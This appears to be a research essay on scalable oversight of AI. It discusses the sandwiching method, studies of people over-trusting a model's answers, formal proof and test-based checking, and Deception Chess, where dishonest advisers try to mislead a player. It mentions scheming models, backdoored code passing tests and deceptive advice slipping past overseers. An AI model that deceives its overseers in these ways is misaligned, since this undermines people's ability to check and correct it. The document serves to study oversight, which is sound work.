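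Oversight differs from these conversations in ways that could help people. The participants were giving opinions on policy, with no correct answer to find and no opposing speaker to point out false claims. Someone whose job is to find errors may be more sceptical. Researchers could test this by giving overseers the same questions with known answers and varying how much the AI may write, with and without an opponent. If longer messages make people accept more wrong answers even with an opponent present, then experiments with short debates have underestimated the danger.

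## What happens to the method when models overtake the experts?

Sandwiching needs a referee who is better than the model. This was easy to arrange in 2022, when experts were far ahead of Anthropic's assistant on exam questions and questions about short stories. Experts have since lost most or all of that lead on the questions used in the early studies.

| Questions | Experts (%) | AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
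| MMLU exams | 90 (estimate) | about 92 (OpenAI's o1, 2024) |
| QuALITY stories | 93.5 | 92.5 (AI judge with the whole story, 2024) |
| GPQA science | 65, or 74 without clear slips | 96 (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |

These scores are only roughly comparable. The AI judge's score comes from Khan and colleagues' study, which offered two answers to each question instead of four. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions whose answers specialists tended to agree on. The other two AI scores are two years old, so newer models can probably do better.

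The usual measure of success, the share of the gap between non-experts and experts that is closed, stops working when models outscore the experts. GPQA's non-experts scored 34 percent alone, 40 points below the experts. By copying a model that scored 96 percent, they would gain 62 points and close 155 percent of the gap. There is also little room left for improvement. A model that gets 96 percent of 198 questions right makes about eight mistakes, and some of those may be mistakes in the answer key. A specialist who gets a quarter of such questions wrong can't reliably settle disagreements between the model and the key.

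### When copying the model beats checking it

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people overseeing a model that answered two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks. They chose the questions so that the model was right on 75 percent of them, and told participants that it was correct most of the time, but not always.

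In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a probability for each answer before and after talking to the model. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers first, which amounts to a one-round debate. Everyone received tips based on what had seemed to help Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as asking about each option separately. The researchers name GPT-3.5 as the model in these conversations, though they mention GPT-4 when explaining how they chose the questions.

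Participants were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to the model, but the model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who had read both arguments scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, but the researchers' planned tests found no significant overall benefit from the arguments.

The model's initial answer was wrong on one of each participant's four questions, or 192 times in all. Participants still reached the right answer in 72 of those cases. But their overall score implies that they answered wrongly in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model was right. They would have scored higher by copying the model every time, though they would have caught none of its errors.

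Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see what had gone right. In 20, the model simply supported the correct answer this time. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or worked out the answer by combining several replies. The researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a competent deceiver.

They also offered a £6 bonus to anyone whose way of questioning improved accuracy by at least 10 points on similar questions when an AI imitated it. Nobody earned it, though one participant came close with long conversations that raised accuracy from 75 to 84.9 percent, apparently because they gave the model more steps in which to correct itself. Telling people about the bonus in advance made no significant difference.

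The second study gave overseers much more time and let them check the model's claims. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers who had already completed a smaller version of the task satisfactorily answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI tools. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the list included finding out exactly what the verbs in the two proposed translations meant.

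People with the list got 73 percent right and people without it got 74 percent, not a significant difference. In the first wave of 67 participants, the list seemed to reduce accuracy slightly (72 percent against 74). That difference disappeared in the second wave of 39, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The lists weren't very good, since specialists thought only about 40 percent of the suggestions would guide a non-expert usefully.

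Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73 percent. Their individual scores ranged from 50 to 90 percent, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main study. The scores of people who had seen GPT-4's answers were clustered much more tightly around its own 75 percent, as expected if they mostly accepted its answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers were useless, but their results suggest that seeing the answers held back some of the best researchers.

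Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms one claim in an answer may come to trust the whole answer, even if another claim is wrong. The researchers expect the same problem when people check whether a powerful model is telling the truth about being aligned, since they know what the model claims before they begin.

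Neither the opposing arguments nor the research lists beat open consultancy overall. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any oversight protocol had beaten it with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant. One encouraging sign came from an exploratory analysis of the first study, where people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found something similar with AI judges.

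Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data and found that, on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to be right. Much of the participants' lead over the model may therefore have come from answering the questions they knew and copying the assistant on the rest. This isn't proof, because the longer conversations could also have happened on harder questions.

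### What an accuracy score hides

With two answers to choose from, an overseer's accuracy depends on three quantities:

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

Here *p* is the share of questions the model gets right, *a* is the share of its right answers that the overseer accepts, and *c* is the share of its wrong answers that the overseer catches. In the first study, *p* was 0.75, *a* was about 0.82 and *c* was about 0.38. An overseer who always copies the model has an *a* of 1 and a *c* of 0, so they score *p*.

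As *p* rises, catching errors adds less to an overseer's score. Suppose the model is right 96 percent of the time, and an overseer catches every error but also rejects one right answer in twenty. This overseer scores 95.2 percent, slightly below the 96 percent scored by someone who accepts every answer without checking. Yet if one of those errors would have let a dangerous system out, the developer would much rather have the overseer who checks.

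The pattern also appears outside oversight experiments. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the AI was better than the people, the two together typically did worse than the AI alone.

Experimenters can partly address this problem by reporting *a* and *c* separately. They can also collect more of the model's errors, or have the model argue for wrong answers, until there are enough to study. This works only as long as somebody knows which answers are wrong.

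### Referees that don't need to be experts

Checking a proof can take much less mathematical skill than finding it. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The research organisation Epoch AI uses Lean to test models on 68 open problems, for which no expert could supply an answer key.

People still have to check that the Lean version of a problem matches what mathematicians meant. Epoch AI had an AI system translate 18 of its 68 problems into Lean and warns that errors may remain. If the translation leaves out a condition, a model may give a valid proof of the wrong statement. Formal proof also works only for questions that people can state exactly, and nobody knows how to write "this test would catch a scheming model" as a theorem.

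Program tests apply to more everyday work. The experimenter chooses inputs and works out the correct outputs, often with a slower, simpler program. For instance, a program that tries every possible delivery route can check a fast route planner's answers on small maps. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. A program with a backdoor that opens for one password would pass nearly any set of tests. Tests also can't show whether the customer asked for the right program.

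Sometimes an experimenter can check overseers' judgments by waiting for the outcome. If overseers judge a model's forecasts of next year's harvests, the experimenter can later compare their judgments with the actual harvests. This works when the outcomes will be known soon and there are many forecasts. A few aren't enough, because luck can make a good forecast look bad. Waiting doesn't work for advice that nobody follows, since nobody finds out what would have happened. Nor can a developer safely test reviewers by releasing a model that may be scheming and waiting to see what happens.

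The remaining substitute is to give experts far more time than the overseers had. Mathematicians marked proofs this way in early 2026 for First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the organisers found AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI then submitted attempts from an internal model. Its count of those that experts thought likely to be correct moved between five and six, and mathematicians found possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

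Experts working slowly can grade almost any task they could eventually understand, including safety assessments that no program can check, but not work that stays beyond them however long they study it. They will also accept any error that their whole field shares.

### Mathematicians with no handicap

In October 2026, mathematicians received far more AI work than they could check when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

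The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, and each result took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A specialist who checked one group a week would need more than seven years to finish, and hardly anyone would be qualified to check them all, because the results range from number theory to mathematical physics.

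About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, thought seven were relevant, and found only one that Lean had checked, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes several other mathematicians. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about serious errors among those without a Lean proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of their own favourite problems.

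These specialists had no handicap imposed on them. They have libraries, colleagues and no deadline, but they still lack time and sometimes understanding. Part of the difficulty for some of them may have been that the texts were badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

Even a successful formal check can leave the written proof in doubt. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids, along with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution.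 But a mathematician who reads only the paper is reading an argument the computer never checked. Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

The collection could support a good oversight experiment. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs, so specialists could first say how confident they are in results that Lean hasn't yet checked. Some would work alone, and others would have an AI critic that pointed to the weakest step. Researchers would then use the later Lean proofs to grade some of the specialists' judgments.

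Results that never receive a Lean proof may still be true, so the researchers would also need manuscripts with known errors. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public, including those it withdrew or repaired. The researchers could use these as long as the specialists hadn't heard about the corrections. This experiment would use the best overseers available without needing to weaken them.

### A grandmaster and two advisers

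In Go and chess, the gap between people and machines is even wider. Cotra had excluded Go because its rules determine who wins. She thought AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, probably made moves that top players couldn't reliably recognise as good, but the result of each game was enough to train it to its full strength.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied that AlphaGo didn't suit her purpose because it really was narrowly superhuman. It knew only about Go and had no hidden knowledge to bring out. Demski doubted that "narrowly superhuman" described GPT-3, because it seemed to know more than the average person about almost any subject people write about.

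Both were discussing how to get a model to use what it knows. The features that put Cotra off Go are useful for an experiment on the overseer, because the game's result remains a reliable check however strong the program becomes, and even a world champion is a weak overseer.

Experiments of this kind have so far been informal. In *Deception Chess*, a series of games among online volunteers, a player chooses moves with the help of stronger advisers, some of whom want the player to lose. In the first game, the player had one honest adviser and two dishonest ones, and played against the chess program Komodo 12. Someone outside the game randomly and privately assigned the advisers' roles. The advisers could explain their suggestions, and the player had to decide whom to believe. The volunteers compared the player's position to that of people who ask AI systems how to solve alignment but can't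 follow the answers well enough to judge them.

One of the dishonest advisers later described suggesting a king move that the player and both other advisers immediately disliked, even though one of those advisers was also trying to make the player lose. A bad suggestion has to look good to someone at the player's level, which limits how much harm a dishonest adviser can do with a single move. But a few games between volunteers can't show how often such advisers succeed. Another reader criticized the design because a player facing a stronger opponent may lose without any deception. A loss to a weaker opponent would be much better evidence that the advisers had caused it.

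Another suggestion was to leave out deception at first. A player would choose between the moves of two chess programs, one stronger than the other, that were both trying to win. Repeating this with pairs of programs at different levels might reveal a point beyond which the player can only guess which move is better. The player might even prefer the weaker program because its moves were easier to understand. Researchers would then have a baseline for measuring how much worse dishonest advice is.

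*Deception Chess* still uses a weak player and human advisers, so it is a form of sandwiching. A version without the handicap would give a grandmaster two chess programs as advisers and have one recommend plausible losing moves. In endings with up to seven pieces, complete databases could mark every decision perfectly. In other positions, a stronger program with more time could mark the decisions, though less reliably. The main weakness is that chess programs give moves and evaluations instead of reasons. The grandmaster could ask what happens after a certain reply, but the experiment couldn't test whether a fluent explanation would mislead them, and that is one of the main dangers with language models.

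Experiments like these can replace artificial handicaps on tasks where a proof checker or the result of a game can be used to score the work. Developers need human overseers least on those tasks, because they can use the same scoring to train the model and check its output. Safety assessments can't be scored this way, so an experimenter studying them needs both a handicapped overseer and experts who are still clearly better than the model. Such experts become harder to find as models improve. Researchers could keep using an older model that specialists still outperform, but they would then be studying how people oversee systems that developers have already replaced.

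Researchers could also use the remaining experts to test whether an oversight method that helps with proofs or chess positions also helps with research judgments. The same people would oversee a model on both kinds of task, and experts would mark the research judgments. If the method helped with both, later results from proofs and games would be stronger evidence about oversight of research judgments. Researchers can make this comparison only while experts can still mark those judgments.
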